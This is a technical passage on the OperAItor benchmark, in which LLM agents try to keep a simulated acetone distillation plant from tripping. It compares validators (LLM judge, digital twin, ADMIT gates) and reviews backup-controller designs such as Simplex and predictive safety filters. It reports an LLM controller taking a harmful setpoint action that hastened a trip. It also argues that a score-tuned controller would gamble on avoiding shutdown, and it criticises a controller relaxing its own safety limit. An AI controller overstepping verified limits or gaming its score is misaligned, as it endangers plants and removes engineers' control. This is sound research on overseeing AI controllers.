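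The simulated plant turns isopropanol into acetone and hydrogen. A heated reactor vents the hydrogen and sends its liquid to a ten-tray distillation column. Vapour from the top of the column condenses against cooling water and collects in the reflux drum. One pump returns about half of this liquid to the top tray as reflux, and another draws off the rest as product, about 4 tonnes of acetone an hour. A steam-heated reboiler at the bottom of the column keeps vapour rising. Each of the five main pumps has a spare. The chemistry is partly invented, since the real reaction takes place in the gas phase at much higher temperatures. The trip limits are not based on a hazard study.

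The BPCS has eight control loops, and the plant has 22 alarms. Six of the eleven SIFs stop the plant in response to very high reactor pressure, high column pressure, high reboiler level, a nearly full or nearly empty reflux drum, or a nearly dry bottom tray. The other five, such as the high-temperature cut-out on the reactor heating, override some equipment while the plant keeps running. The order of authority described earlier applies here, so an active SIF overrides anything the LLM requests.

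The twenty test scenarios draw on ten faults: four pump failures, a restricted reactor outlet, a failing hydrogen vent, a reactor heater stuck on high, a pressure sensor that reads too low, a loss of condenser cooling, and a leaking reflux drum. Ten scenarios have one fault, seven have two, and three have three. The first fault always begins at minute 10.

Vyas and Mercangöz first ran each scenario without intervention to find out when the plant would trip. They then set the faults to end ten minutes after that time, to simulate a repair. The LLM therefore only has to keep the plant away from the six limits until the repair. A simulated shift operator resets latched functions afterwards, but no simulated operator responds to alarms, so every comparison is against a plant running without operator intervention during the fault.

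Each decision allows four proposals of up to three commands each. The effect of this limit on the LLM depends on how often a decision can start, and the campaign used two schedules. Under the repeated schedule, a new decision could begin every five minutes for as long as the monitoring still detected a fault. A drum leak that takes 36 minutes to trip the plant would give the LLM about seven decisions, or up to 28 proposals. Under the event-driven schedule, the LLM got one decision per fault and another only if a new top-priority alarm sounded or another pump failed, so it could have no further chance to propose commands after four rejections.

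GPT-5 nano ran under both schedules. Qwen3 8B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.2 3B, open models small enough to run on local hardware, ran only under the event-driven one. Under each schedule it used, each model ran twenty scenarios with each of five validation set-ups, for a total of 100 runs on the repeated schedule and 400 on the event-driven one.

### Five ways to check a proposal

Every proposal must first be executable. The set-ups differ in what else they check and in what they do when all four proposals fail.

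| Set-up | Further check | After four failed proposals |
|---|---|---|
| No validation | None | No special rule |
| LLM judge | A second call to the same LLM must approve the proposal | No new command |
| Digital twin | A 30-minute simulation must show full recovery | The best proposal goes ahead if it beats doing nothing; otherwise no new command |
| ADMIT T0–T3 | Four gates with fixed rules | No new command |
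| ADMIT T0–T4 | The same gates and a 30-minute simulation | No new command |

Full recovery requires the abnormal readings to return to normal and stay there for at least two minutes, with no protective limit crossed and no new high-priority alarm. Under the repeated schedule, only 3 percent of GPT-5 nano's decisions with the twin met this standard on the first proposal, so the controller relied heavily on revision and the second-best rule.

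That rule ranks proposals in a strict order. A proposal that avoids a trip within 30 minutes ranks above one that doesn't, and among those that trip, a later trip ranks above an earlier one. The number of remaining problems and the time the plant spends outside its acceptable range matter only when proposals tie on those criteria. A plan that postpones a trip from minute 28 to minute 29 therefore ranks higher even if it keeps the plant in worse condition throughout, and a plan that postpones it to minute 31 counts as avoiding the trip. The LLM gets another decision ten minutes after a plan of this kind goes ahead, which is a partial safeguard.

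ADMIT, short for Admissible Decisions for Machine Interventions, works quite differently. The LLM has to submit a structured record with each proposal, and ordinary code checks the record gate by gate. Suppose the LLM wants to start the spare reflux pump:

- **T0, record integrity.** The record must be complete, and everything it refers to must exist.
- **T1, evidence.** The record must cite suitable entries in a log that the platform compiles from measurements, alarms and equipment states, such as the entry for the failed pump. The LLM's own diagnosis does not count as evidence.
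- **T2, hazard.** The record must identify the hazard that the action addresses, here the loss of liquid in the column.
- **T3, admissibility.** The action must suit the LLM's authority, the plant's operating mode and the written procedures. The gate also covers stated confidence, whether the action is reversible, and a recovery plan for riskier actions. Setpoint changes, for example, are off limits once the plant has tripped.
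- **T4, consequences.** A 30-minute simulation compares the plan with doing nothing.

T4 uses a margin that equals 1 at normal operation and 0 at the protective limit. For a variable s with an upper limit L and a normal value s₀,

m = (L − s) / (L − s₀).

The reactor normally runs at 335.7 K and its temperature function acts at 348 K, so at 345 K the margin is 3/12.3, or about 0.24. The gate tracks the smallest margin of any monitored variable. It rejects a plan that crosses a limit or whose lowest margin is more than 0.2 below the lowest margin with no action. So if the plant is heading for a trip anyway, T4 will reject a plan that only delays the trip, whereas the digital-twin set-up would send it.

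*ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) sets out the general framework behind these gates. A good result at one gate cannot make up for a failure at another. Proposals that pass can then be ranked by usefulness (T5), and an audit trail (T6) lets a reviewer reconstruct the verdict. Verifying, holding and escalating all count as valid actions when the evidence is poor or the AI lacks authority. The AI's authority can shrink during an incident, but the LLM cannot expand it by generating arguments for a bolder step.

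The rules are still human engineering judgements. Misra and colleagues warn that a missing procedure or a wrong limit in the plant profile can produce misleading verdicts, and they disclaim any safety certification. OperAItor is not an independent test of ADMIT, since Vyas and Mercangöz are two of the framework's four authors. The profile for this plant includes the twenty benchmark cases, so its rules may suit these faults better than unexpected ones.

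Some separate evidence supports deterministic checks. Schall (2026), in *Safe integration of Large Language Models into industrial process control*, compared LLM proposals with the plant's piping and instrumentation diagram to check, among other things, whether a named valve exists, whether it can be operated, and what lies downstream of it. In 43 deliberately constructed proposals, the checks caught every fault of the kinds they covered. In 50 further LLM runs, the share with unsafe proposals ranged from 10 to 70 percent depending on the scenario, and the checks again caught all of those in the covered categories. All the scenarios were synthetic. The restriction to covered categories matters a good deal, because most ways of harming a plant involve a real valve and a permitted value.

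### What validation changed

With no agent, 18 of the 20 scenarios ended in a plant stop. Validated agents using GPT-5 nano, Qwen3 8B or Mistral 7B reduced this to between five and eight under the event-driven schedule. The table gives the number of stops out of 20, with the mean time per decision in brackets.

| Model and schedule | No validation | LLM judge | Digital twin | ADMIT T0–T3 | ADMIT T0–T4 |
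|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano, repeated | 9 (21 s) | 11 (29 s) | 5 (167 s) | 5 (42 s) | 6 (143 s) |
| GPT-5 nano, event-driven | 7 (8 s) | 6 (20 s) | 7 (118 s) | 5 (28 s) | 7 (99 s) |
| Qwen3 8B, event-driven | 7 (66 s) | 7 (96 s) | 7 (336 s) | 8 (219 s) | 7 (398 s) |
| Mistral 7B, event-driven | 7 (76 s) | 7 (66 s) | 7 (405 s) | 7 (196 s) | 7 (361 s) |
| Llama 3.2 3B, event-driven | 13 (138 s) | 15 (164 s) | 12 (109 s) | 7 (90 s) | 9 (191 s) |

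Validation explains little of the fall from 18 for the three stronger models. On the event-driven schedule, all three also stopped the plant seven times without validation. This is probably because most set-ups failed in seven of the scenarios, four with lost condenser cooling and three with a leaking reflux drum, regardless of the validator.

That leaves eleven scenarios in which the plant stops without an agent but an agent can usually prevent the stop. Eight of them include a failed pump with a working spare. A fixed rule that starts the spare whenever the main pump fails would probably have prevented those eight stops without an LLM, leaving ten stops. Vyas and Mercangöz report no such comparison, although Vyas and colleagues say themselves that an LLM is the wrong tool where a rule base already captures the problem. The LLM's unique contribution may be limited to the other three scenarios,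 in which a failing vent or a false pressure reading takes nearly three hours or more to trip the plant.

Validation mattered more under the repeated schedule, where the LLM had more chances to do damage. In the failing-vent scenario, GPT-5 nano without validation kept cutting throughput and changing the pressure setpoint. The fault ended at about minute 188, but the interventions had upset the balance between reactor and column, and the plant stopped at minute 237 when the reflux drum ran low. The LLM judge let through a similar series of interventions, and the plant stopped at minute 246. A mitigation chosen with the digital twin kept the same plant running.

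The judge is the weakest validator. It worsened results for GPT-5 nano under the repeated schedule and for Llama, and improved them slightly in one other case. A second call to the same LLM can easily repeat the first call's mistake. *Catching One in Five* (2026), which studies LLM judges of customer-transaction agents, cites earlier work in which GPT-4 and Claude found far fewer of the errors in LLM answers than humans did.

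Llama had 13 stops without validation, 15 with the judge and 7 with T0–T3. The gates can't fully explain the drop by blocking bad commands, because in the four scenarios with a single failed pump, Llama did nothing at all without validation, while with T0–T3 it started the spare within two and a half minutes of simulated time. Vyas and Mercangöz suggest that the structured record and the feedback after each rejection helped the small model find a usable command, though their experiment doesn't separate this effect from those of the gates, the planning step or the retries.

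Adding the T4 simulation to the other gates improved the count only for Qwen3 and worsened it for GPT-5 nano and Llama. This could be partly because T4 rejects plans that only delay a trip, even though a delay is useful when a repair is ten minutes away.

Small differences deserve little weight, though, because each combination of model, validator and scenario ran only once. GPT-5 nano made five stops with T0–T3 and seven without validation. If chance alone decided the two scenarios in that gap, both would go the same way half the time. Llama's gap of six is harder to dismiss, because all six would go the same way by chance about once in 32 tries, assuming that the two set-ups disagreed on no other scenario.

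### How a wrong action used up the remaining time

An executable command can still be harmful, as in the case of the leaking reflux drum. With no agent, the plant tripped at about minute 46. GPT-5 nano without validation brought the trip forward to about minute 23 by lowering the drum level setpoint, presumably because the level was falling and a lower target would eliminate the deviation.

A rough balance at the plant's normal flows explains the difference. The condenser delivers about 153 kmol of liquid an hour to the drum. Reflux takes 80 and product takes 73, and the leak takes another 100. As the level falls, the level loop cuts the product flow. Even with that flow at zero, the drum loses

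80 + 100 − 153 = 27 kmol an hour,

or about 16 kmol in the 36 minutes between the start of the leak and the trip. If the setpoint drops, the loop treats the drum as too full and keeps drawing product. The loss is then about 100 kmol an hour, and the same 16 kmol lasts ten minutes. The actual run lasted 13.

The action made the situation worse. An operator called at minute 15 would have had about half an hour to respond if the AI controller had not acted, but only eight minutes after it did. A fallback that relies on the time left before a trip has to allow for the possibility that the controller has already shortened it.

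With the digital twin, the same LLM settled on a better plan, which cut throughput and raised the target temperature at the top of the column. The temperature loop then sent less reflux, and the drum kept enough liquid until the leak ended. Describing the loops and the drum's contents in the prompt did not replace this test. In a supplementary experiment, GPT-5 nano and the larger GPT-5 mini were given that information but kept proposing more reflux in several trials while the drum was draining.

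However, the twin was an exact copy of the simulated plant, with the same equations, current state and active fault. No twin of a real plant could match it so exactly. A real twin would have to be told which fault to simulate, and the diagnosis could be wrong. In the event-driven runs, the rule-based diagnosis ranked an actual fault first in 14 of the 20 scenarios. In the other six, a twin that relied on the top diagnosis would have tested the LLM's plan against the wrong fault. In scenarios with several faults, even a correct top diagnosis could leave the others out.

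### Would the answers have arrived in time?

The simulated clock stops during each decision, so a six-minute decision had the same effect as a six-second one. Vyas and Mercangöz acknowledge this and don't present the results as real-time performance. They also report decision times, which make it possible to estimate what would have happened if the clock had kept running.

Of the single faults, failure of the reflux pump leaves the least time to respond. It begins at minute 10 and trips the plant 414 seconds later, at minute 16.9, when the bottom tray runs nearly dry. In a separate test, the statistical monitoring confirmed this fault within 2.0 minutes. After 120 seconds for detection, 294 seconds remain to choose an action and for it to take effect. Under the event-driven schedule, an alarm can also start a decision, so a pump alarm could save up to 120 seconds.

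| Model, with the digital twin | Mean decision time | Time left after 120 s of detection | Time left if an alarm starts the decision at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 118 s | 176 s | 296 s |
| Qwen3 8B | 336 s | 42 s too late | 78 s |
| Mistral 7B | 405 s | 111 s too late | 9 s |

GPT-5 nano would probably have acted in time. Mistral would have been too late in practice on either assumption, because nine seconds is hardly enough for a pump to start and the returning liquid to run down the column to the bottom tray. With T0–T4, Qwen3 and Mistral averaged 398 and 361 seconds, which is no better. With the gates but without simulation, they took 219 and 196 seconds, leaving a margin of 75 to 98 seconds after detection.

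This estimate uses mean times across all twenty scenarios. A failed pump is one of the easier faults, so an LLM may well have solved it with its first proposal, in less than the average time. A set-up whose average time is just within the deadline will miss it on slower decisions.

Most of the other faults allow more time. The failed product pump gives 12.4 minutes and the drum leak 36. Among the scenarios that agents could usually rescue, only two include a failed reflux pump, and both leave 6.9 minutes between that failure and the trip. If the clock had kept running while agents decided, the slowest set-ups might therefore have had about nine stops instead of seven. The count could be higher if faults overlap. In one scenario the bottoms pump fails two minutes after the product pump, so a decision that took 336 seconds would still be based on plant data from before the second failure.

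Results from video games suggest that a running clock can even reverse how models rank. *The World Won't Wait* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested the same models on games with the clock paused and with it running. With the clock paused, GPT-6.1-sol, which took about 19 seconds per response, beat Jev, which answers in about half a second, in five of six games. With the clock running, GPT-6.1-sol averaged 1.51 points out of 100 and Jev averaged 13.51. Plants also keep changing while a model decides, as the heaters did in the earlier hardware test, but a distillation column changes much more slowly than a game of Snake, so the size of the gap doesn't carry over.

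The best way to speed up decisions depends on the model. In GPT-5 nano's runs with the twin, the simulations took 117 of the 147 minutes of decision time, so a faster simulator would have saved much more time than a faster LLM. The local models needed 22 to 115 seconds for a single LLM call on the researchers' hardware, and one of the main reasons for choosing such models is to avoid a cloud service. In *From Detection to Action*, by contrast, GPT-4.1-mini took under five seconds for its planning and action calls on the mixing module. The delay therefore depends on the particular model, computer and simulator, and some of it will disappear as these improve.

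Another approach is to do the slow work in advance. Pan and colleagues had GPT-6.1-sol study Jev's failures between games and write instructions for Jev, which raised its average from 13.51 to 24.19 with no slow calls during play. *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (2025) reports that, as time pressure rose, agents combining quick reactions with longer planning did better than agents with only one of the two. For the reflux pump, engineers could approve in advance an immediate start of the spare, and the LLM could then deal with whatever remains wrong.

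Whichever model is used, the validator should also account for the time a decision takes. The 30-minute simulation in OperAItor starts from the plant's state when the decision begins and applies the action immediately, which is correct only if the plant is paused during the decision. On a live plant, the simulation should run under the old settings for as long as the decision is likely to take before applying the action. The validator would then correctly reject an action that would work immediately but fail if applied after a five-minute decision.

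### Four faults with no acceptable single action

Some faults leave an AI controller with no useful action to propose. In the four condenser scenarios, the condenser's effectiveness falls to a fifth of normal. Its cooling-water valve is usually about 60 percent open, so even with the valve fully open, the condenser can remove only about a third of the usual heat at the same temperatures. Vapour that should condense stays in the column and raises the pressure, while the pumps keep emptying the drum. In the scenario with no other fault, the plant trips at minute 23.2. In the other three, the reflux pump also fails, and the plant trips three to four minutes sooner.

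Vyas and Mercangöz examined these cases separately from the 500 runs. For each of the twenty scenarios, they simulated a catalogue of permitted actions when the monitoring confirmed a fault: starting spare pumps, changing throughput, venting the reactor, starting emergency cooling, and changing the column's temperature setpoints. A program used these forecasts to pick the admissible action with the largest safety margin, or escalated if none kept the plant within its limits. It escalated in all four condenser scenarios.

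The finding covers only single actions. A proposal in the main campaign could contain three commands, so some combination or sequence might have worked. But most set-ups stopped the plant in these scenarios too, so it is reasonable to treat the scenarios as faults an operator would want to hear about immediately.

In a separate test, the monitoring confirmed a loss of condenser cooling within 1.5 minutes, which leaves 11.7 minutes before the trip if there is no other fault. If the model takes its average decision time before giving up, a person or a shutdown sequence still has almost ten minutes to act with GPT-5 nano and about five with Mistral. This search is wasted, and it is likely to take longer than average because every proposal fails.

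A plant could avoid much of this delay by screening the catalogue as soon as the monitoring confirms a fault. The forecasts don't depend on anything the LLM writes, so they can run while it drafts its first proposal. If no single permitted action keeps the plant within its limits, the software can alert the operator at once while the LLM keeps looking for a combination that does. The screening would need a trustworthy twin, and if it wrongly found that no action works, it would alert the operator unnecessarily.

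ADMIT accepts escalation as a valid action, but in the 500 runs the LLM had no command to call for help or begin an orderly shutdown. An LLM that correctly recognised a hopeless fault therefore could not give the right response. It could only choose to do nothing, and the plant then tripped, just as it would have if the LLM had failed four times.

The score would not have rewarded an early shutdown anyway, since every plant stop costs $20,000 ($5,000 for the shutdown and $15,000 for the restart). Normal operation earns $34,202 over the twenty scenarios, which total about 47 hours, or roughly $720 an hour. One stop therefore wipes out the earnings from about 28 hours of normal operation. The 18 stops without an agent account for $360,000 of the $399,080 difference between the faulty plant and a healthy one, so the dollar savings mostly reflect the number of stops.

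If the LLM had been able to shut the plant down ten minutes before a trip, doing so would have cost the same $20,000 plus about $120 in lost production. The score would rank this just below waiting for the SIS to act, even though an early shutdown could have left the safety function unused and put less strain on the equipment. A controller tuned to this score would learn to keep the plant running, because that saves $20,000 if the plant avoids a trip and costs nothing extra if it doesn't.

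A failed gamble can do much more harm in a real plant, because the safety function may not work. OperAItor's safety logic reads the true state of the plant and always issues the correct command, although a damaged valve can still fail to carry it out. The benchmark therefore rarely tests an AI controller that finds no validated action together with a SIF that has a hidden failure, which is the combination that matters most for the earlier hazard calculations. The published table of stops also omits how often the five SIFs that let the plant continue had to act, and each of those occasions is a demand too.

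Several of these gaps would be fairly easy to close, because the simulator is open source and can already keep its clock running during decisions. Adding an orderly shutdown, a call to an operator with a realistic response time, and a small chance that each SIF fails would make the benchmark a test of the handover. The score would then need separate penalties for a planned shutdown, a trip and a failed trip, with the penalty for a failed trip far larger than the other two.

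## Backup controllers: handing over before it is too late

When the LLM in the OperAItor benchmark found nothing useful to do, it could only leave the plant alone until a safety function stopped the plant. A backup controller is a simple, well-understood controller that takes over without stopping the plant, for instance by cutting the feed and then holding the level steady. It has to start early enough to work, and a limit on the number of proposals does not ensure that. Control engineers were working on this timing problem decades before anyone put an LLM in a control loop.

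### The Simplex design

The best-known solution grew out of factory upgrades. In *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995) describe a research department that improved a product's yield and quality with new setpoints and a slightly different processing sequence. The changes worked on a pilot plant, but the line manager wouldn't allow them in the real one because the technician who wrote the control code had left, and the last attempt to modify it had stopped the whole process.

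Running the program on several computers and taking a majority vote doesn't solve this, because every copy contains the same design errors. Voting also blocks upgrades. If a minority of the computers run the new version, the others outvote them, and if a majority run it and it has a bug, the system fails. Sha and colleagues instead combine two different controllers, which may give different commands as long as both meet the safety requirements. They compare this to the oxygen masks on an airliner, which are much less effective than a pressurised cabin but keep the passengers alive.

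Their design, called Simplex, combines an advanced controller that performs well but that nobody has proved safe with a simple controller that performs less well but that engineers have verified. A decision module lets the advanced controller run the plant only while the simple one could still recover from whatever the advanced one does. In one demonstration, a personal computer balancing an inverted pendulum kept it under control while audience members put bugs of their choice into the control software. *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) applied the design to plasma-enhanced chemical vapour deposition, a standard process in chip manufacturing.

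The backup can be as simple as a fixed manoeuvre. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, a 2021 introduction to the field, gives the example of Auto GCAS, whose safety controller keeps aircraft from flying into the ground with a predefined roll and pull. A process plant's equivalent might be a short sequence that closes the feed and opens the cooling.

*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) illustrates the principle with sorting. A fast but unverified program gets a time limit to sort a list. If it finishes in time and a simple check confirms the order, the system uses its answer. Otherwise, a slow, verified program sorts the list. An AI controller with a validator and an attempt limit follows almost the same pattern, but a faulty plant, unlike an unsorted list, may become impossible for the backup to recover after a minute's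 delay.

For physical systems, Sha therefore proposes checking instead whether the simple controller could still stabilise the system after the complex controller's command is carried out. If it could, the command is safe to carry out, even if nobody can tell whether it is correct. Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777, which has a normal controller with its own sophisticated software and a secondary controller based on the 747's control laws, by then more than 25 years old. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the region that the secondary controller can stabilise.

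OperAItor's digital twin applies a stricter test than Sha's, because an action must resolve the fault to pass. Sha's test allows an action that does nothing useful, as long as the backup can still recover the plant afterwards. The two tests are complementary, since an action can pass a 30-minute simulation and still put the plant in a state the backup can't recover from if the simulation is wrong.

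### Recoverable states

*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines the states the backup can handle. A state is admissible if it meets all safety constraints and operating limits. The recoverable set, R, is a set of admissible states such that if the backup takes over in any of them, the plant stays in R from then on and so never crosses a limit.

Many admissible states are not recoverable. A car ten metres from a wall at motorway speed hasn't hit anything, but it can no longer brake in time. Likewise, a rule that switches to the backup controller only after a limit is crossed switches too late. Even checking that the plant is in R now is not enough, because it may leave R before the next check. A common remedy is to shrink R by a margin based on how fast the plant can change and the time between checks, and to switch as soon as the plant is outside the smaller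 set.

For some systems, R has a simple formula. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) describes a design in which R is an ellipsoid, the set of states x for which xᵀPx < 1. The matrix P is fixed and comes from the design of the backup, so the decision module only has to evaluate xᵀPx to check whether a state is in R.

### A tank with a rising level

Suppose a tank holds 80 cubic metres and the SIS trips at 100. The backup throttles the feed and needs 3 minutes to stop the rise. Each attempt by the AI controller takes 1 minute. To be cautious, assume that the full net inflow continues until the backup has finished. If V is the volume in the tank and q the net inflow per minute, the tank is recoverable as long as

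V + 3q ≤ 100.

| Net inflow (m³ a minute) | Backup must start by (m³) | Time until then | Full attempts allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97 | 17 min | 17 |
| 2 | 94 | 7 min | 7 |
| 4 | 88 | 2 min | 2 |
| 6 | 82 | 20 s | 0 |

At an inflow of 7, the backup should have started at a level of 79, so it can no longer prevent a trip, even though the level is 20 cubic metres below the trip point.

With a fixed limit of four attempts, as in OperAItor, the AI controller hands over to the backup at 88 cubic metres when the inflow is 2, although it has time for three more attempts. When the inflow is 4, it hands over at 96, and the tank trips one minute later, before the backup has had the three minutes it needs. No fixed limit would suit both inflows.

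Calculating the limit once, when the fault appears, isn't enough either. Suppose the inflow starts at 2 cubic metres per minute, which allows seven attempts, and doubles after the third. The tank then holds 86 cubic metres, and the backup must start by the time it holds 88, half a minute later. A controller still using the original calculation would allow four more attempts.

A simpler method than counting attempts is to have a separate program check V + 3q every second and start the backup at the boundary, even if the LLM is halfway through a proposal. The margin needed to cover the time between checks is then very small, because at an inflow of 4 the volume rises by less than 0.07 cubic metres a second. The LLM's speed no longer affects safety, only how many ideas it can try. This matters because average decision times in OperAItor ranged from 8 seconds to nearly 7 minutes. Vyas and colleagues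 likewise argue that the process dynamics should set the time budget, and that the choice between a cloud model and a local one should depend on that budget.

The check must also continue after the validator accepts an action. Suppose the validator accepts the seventh proposal when the tank holds 94 cubic metres. If the action takes 4 minutes to stop an inflow of 2 cubic metres per minute, the tank trips after 3 minutes, before the action has finished. At the boundary, an accepted action must therefore stop the inflow at least as fast as the backup would.

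A working backup could remove most of the extra demands on the safety system. In the earlier example, the AI controller reaches its limit once a month, and the safety function is designed for one demand in ten years. If the backup fails one time in a hundred, the twelve handovers a year cause 0.12 demands a year, close to the design figure of 0.1. But that failure rate is comparable to that of a SIL 1 safety function, so engineers would have to build and test the backup to that standard. The backup also has to be independent of the safety function, including having its own valve.

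### Keeping a checked plan in hand

Basic Simplex requires engineers to work out the recoverable set in advance. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, avoid this with a predictive safety filter, which searches for a safe fallback each time the learning controller proposes a command. They designed the filter for reinforcement learning, in which a controller improves by trial and error, but it works with any source of commands, including a human.

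At each time step, the filter does the following:

1. It takes the proposed input, u_L, and looks for a sequence of N inputs that starts as close to u_L as possible. According to the model, the sequence must keep the plant within its limits and end in a terminal safe set, a region where a known simple controller can hold the plant indefinitely.
2. If it finds such a sequence, it applies the first input, which is u_L itself whenever u_L is safe. The remaining inputs become the backup plan.
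3. If it finds none, it falls back on the plan from the step before, which still leads to the terminal set with one step fewer to go.

In symbols, with f as the model, X and U as the permitted states and inputs, and S as the terminal safe set, the filter solves

minimise ‖u_L − u₀‖ subject to xᵢ₊₁ = f(xᵢ, uᵢ), xᵢ ∈ X, uᵢ ∈ U and x_N ∈ S.

If the model is perfect and a plan exists at the start, a plan exists at every later step. The filter applies an input only as part of a complete plan, so if the next search finds no acceptable new action, the rest of that plan is still valid. If searches keep failing, the plant follows the plan into S, where the simple controller takes over.

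In the tank, the backup plan is to throttle the feed for three minutes, and the terminal set is a steady level below the trip. Before allowing another one-minute attempt, the filter would check that the backup could still succeed if it started a minute later, which means V + 4q ≤ 100. An attempt may begin at up to 92 cubic metres when the inflow is 2, and at up to 84 when it is 4. Starting from 80, this again allows seven attempts at the lower inflow and two at the higher.

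The filter can also modify a command instead of rejecting it. If an LLM proposes too much feed, the filter can apply the closest safe amount, which avoids a round of reprompting. This works less well for the on-off commands in OperAItor, because there is no safe halfway point between starting a pump and leaving it off. A modified setpoint may also no longer fit the other commands in the same proposal.

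Wabersich and Zeilinger tested the filter on a controller learning to swing a simulated pendulum from hanging down, at 0 degrees, to upright, at 180 degrees, without passing 185 degrees. The terminal safe set was a slow swing within 30 degrees of hanging down, where the pendulum needs no control. After eight practice runs, about 30 seconds of experience, the controller got the pendulum upright without breaking a limit, whereas it did break the limits when it learned without the filter. The filter intervened less often as the model improved.

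### What the guarantee assumes

With an imperfect model, the plant drifts away from the plan, so the filter needs room for error. Wabersich and Zeilinger plan against limits that get tighter with each step into the future. At step i, the plan may use only a fraction 1 − εᵢ of the permitted range, where

εᵢ = ε (1 − ρ^(i/2)) / (1 − ρ^(1/2)).

Here ε sets how much error to allow for, and ρ, between 0 and 1, describes how quickly feedback can pull the plant back to the plan (smaller is quicker). The pendulum test used ε = 0.02 and ρ = 0.99 with plans of 20 steps. By the last step, the limits had shrunk by about 38 percent, which is a large loss of operating range. A better model or stronger feedback would reduce this loss.

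Wabersich and Zeilinger prove that, with at least a chosen probability, the system stays within all its limits at all times. The proof requires a feasible plan at the start, a safe terminal set, and a plant that feedback can steer back towards the plan. It also requires the difference between plant and model to stay within a sufficiently small bound. The theorem shows that such a bound exists for any given tightening but does not give its value. For the pendulum, they chose the tightening by running simulations.

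The bound on model error is the hardest of these conditions to meet in a faulty plant. Normal operating data are little help in predicting how a plant behaves with a burst pipe, and unforeseen faults are the main reason for wanting an LLM. Disturbances must also stay within the bound. If the tank has reached 88 cubic metres at an inflow of 4 and another feed line opens, raising the inflow to 6, the stored plan no longer works because the backup should have started at 82.

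The filter also relies on an accurate measurement of the current state. If the level gauge reads 3 cubic metres too low and the inflow is 2, the backup starts at a reading of 94, when the tank holds 97. The level then rises towards 103, and an SIS with its own gauge trips the plant.

Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021) acknowledge in *Predictive control barrier functions* that even minor deviations from the model can make the filter fail. They add a second planning problem, which always has a solution because it treats the limits as soft. It steers the system back to states where the original filter works. This is valuable when a limit concerns wear or product quality, but if the limit is a trip point, the SIS will have stopped the plant before the recovery is complete.

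### Controllers that anticipate the safety system

For the handover, chemical engineers have instead given the main controller information about the safety system. Most of this work uses model predictive control (MPC), which predicts the plant's behaviour over a short horizon, chooses the best sequence of moves, carries out the first and repeats the calculation. A predictive safety filter is a form of MPC designed only for safety.

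Panagiotis Christofides's group at the University of California, Los Angeles, accounts for how a trip changes the plant. For example, if the SIS shuts a valve in the same line as a control valve, moving the control valve no longer has any effect. In *Accounting for Safety System Activation within Economic Model Predictive Control*, Albalawi, Wu and colleagues (2017) therefore have the controller switch to a different model from the point where it predicts a trip. They also examine what happens if a predicted trip does not occur, or if a trip occurs that the controller did not predict.

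The first of these errors could be dangerous because a controller that predicts the SIS will cut the feed is less likely to cut it itself. It would then be relying on a function that may have a hidden failure. Albalawi and colleagues also study extra constraints that push the controller to avoid the trip, which seems a safer way to use the prediction.

Ordinary control loops can benefit from the same information. *On Integration of Feedback Control and Safety Systems* (2018) reports that a pressurised separator performed better in simulation when one of its loops used different tuning depending on whether the safety system was active.

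Garcia (2021), in *Two Case Studies on the Operational Safety of Chemical Processes*, a thesis from the same group, gives numbers for a similar vessel. The simulated flash drum separates a mixture of light hydrocarbons into vapour and liquid at 10 bar and 25 °C. A relief valve opens at 10.5 bar, and the drum can withstand 12. The MPC can change only the heating of the feed, normally 87.6 kW. It tries to keep a score called the Safeness Index below 6:

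S = 1000 (ΔT/25)² + 3000 (ΔP/10)²,

where ΔT and ΔP are the rises above normal temperature and pressure, and a fall counts as zero. If the temperature is normal, the relief valve opens at an index of 7.5. The threshold of 6 corresponds to about 10.45 bar, so the margin is only 0.05 bar.

Garcia then partly closed the vapour outlet, which is normally 50 percent open. At 45 percent, the index stayed below 6. At 35 percent, it passed 6 for a few seconds, the controller cut the heating to zero, and the pressure peaked just below the level that opens the relief valve. At 10 percent, the controller again cut the heating to zero, but the relief valve still opened. After it closed, the controller brought the drum back to normal. Coordination thus kept the relief valve from opening after the moderate disturbance and helped the drum recover after the severe one.

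However, the index doesn't measure whether the plant can still recover. When the outlet closes to 10 percent, temperature and pressure are still normal and the index is zero, but the drum is probably already beyond what the heater can correct. The tank at 80 cubic metres has the same problem, since the level alone doesn't indicate whether the inflow is 2 or 7. Garcia's controller predicts the index, but only five seconds ahead, and a prediction is useful for a handover only if it covers the time the backup needs.

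A more recent study shows how short a warning can be. *Towards Safety-Intelligent Cyber-Physical Systems* (Tizon, Liu and colleagues, 2026) simulated a hydrogen store in which a metal alloy heats up as it absorbs the gas. With fixed settings, the temperature peaked at 378 K, above the recommended limit of 358 K. With risk-based MPC, the controller forecast after two seconds that the risk would exceed the risk limit within the next ten seconds. Three seconds later the risk was already about twice that limit, and the temperature later peaked at 372 K.

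The limit was achievable in principle, since an optimisation calculated in advance kept the peak at 354 K with about two and a half times the cooling water of the fixed settings. The MPC reduced the overshoot but did not prevent it, so its forecast worked better as an alarm than as a signal to hand over.

Tizon and colleagues also tested a version that relaxes the temperature limit based on its estimate of the risk. The temperature peaked at 367 K, below a relaxed limit of 371 K, and they count the avoided shutdown as an advantage. That is reasonable for a limit that protects performance, but relaxing a safety limit this way would let the controller set its own level of protection. A separate SIF set at 358 K would still trip.

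*Model-Predictive Safety System for Predictive Detection of Operation Hazards* describes an alarm system that predicts when no controller is, or will be, able to keep the process safe. The system does not control the process itself. A plant could use it alongside a Simplex rule, which hands over earlier, while the backup can still keep the process safe. If the alarm sounds, the plant should shut down at once rather than try the backup or another proposal.

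### Can anyone compute the set for a whole plant?

One line of arithmetic is enough for the tank because it has one level and one flow. A refinery unit has hundreds of interacting variables, and a calculation that covers every combination becomes unmanageable. Engineers can use a smaller set of states from which they are sure the backup can recover, but the backup will then sometimes take over when it doesn't need to. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) still treats describing the recoverable region as the constraint on a safe switching rule.

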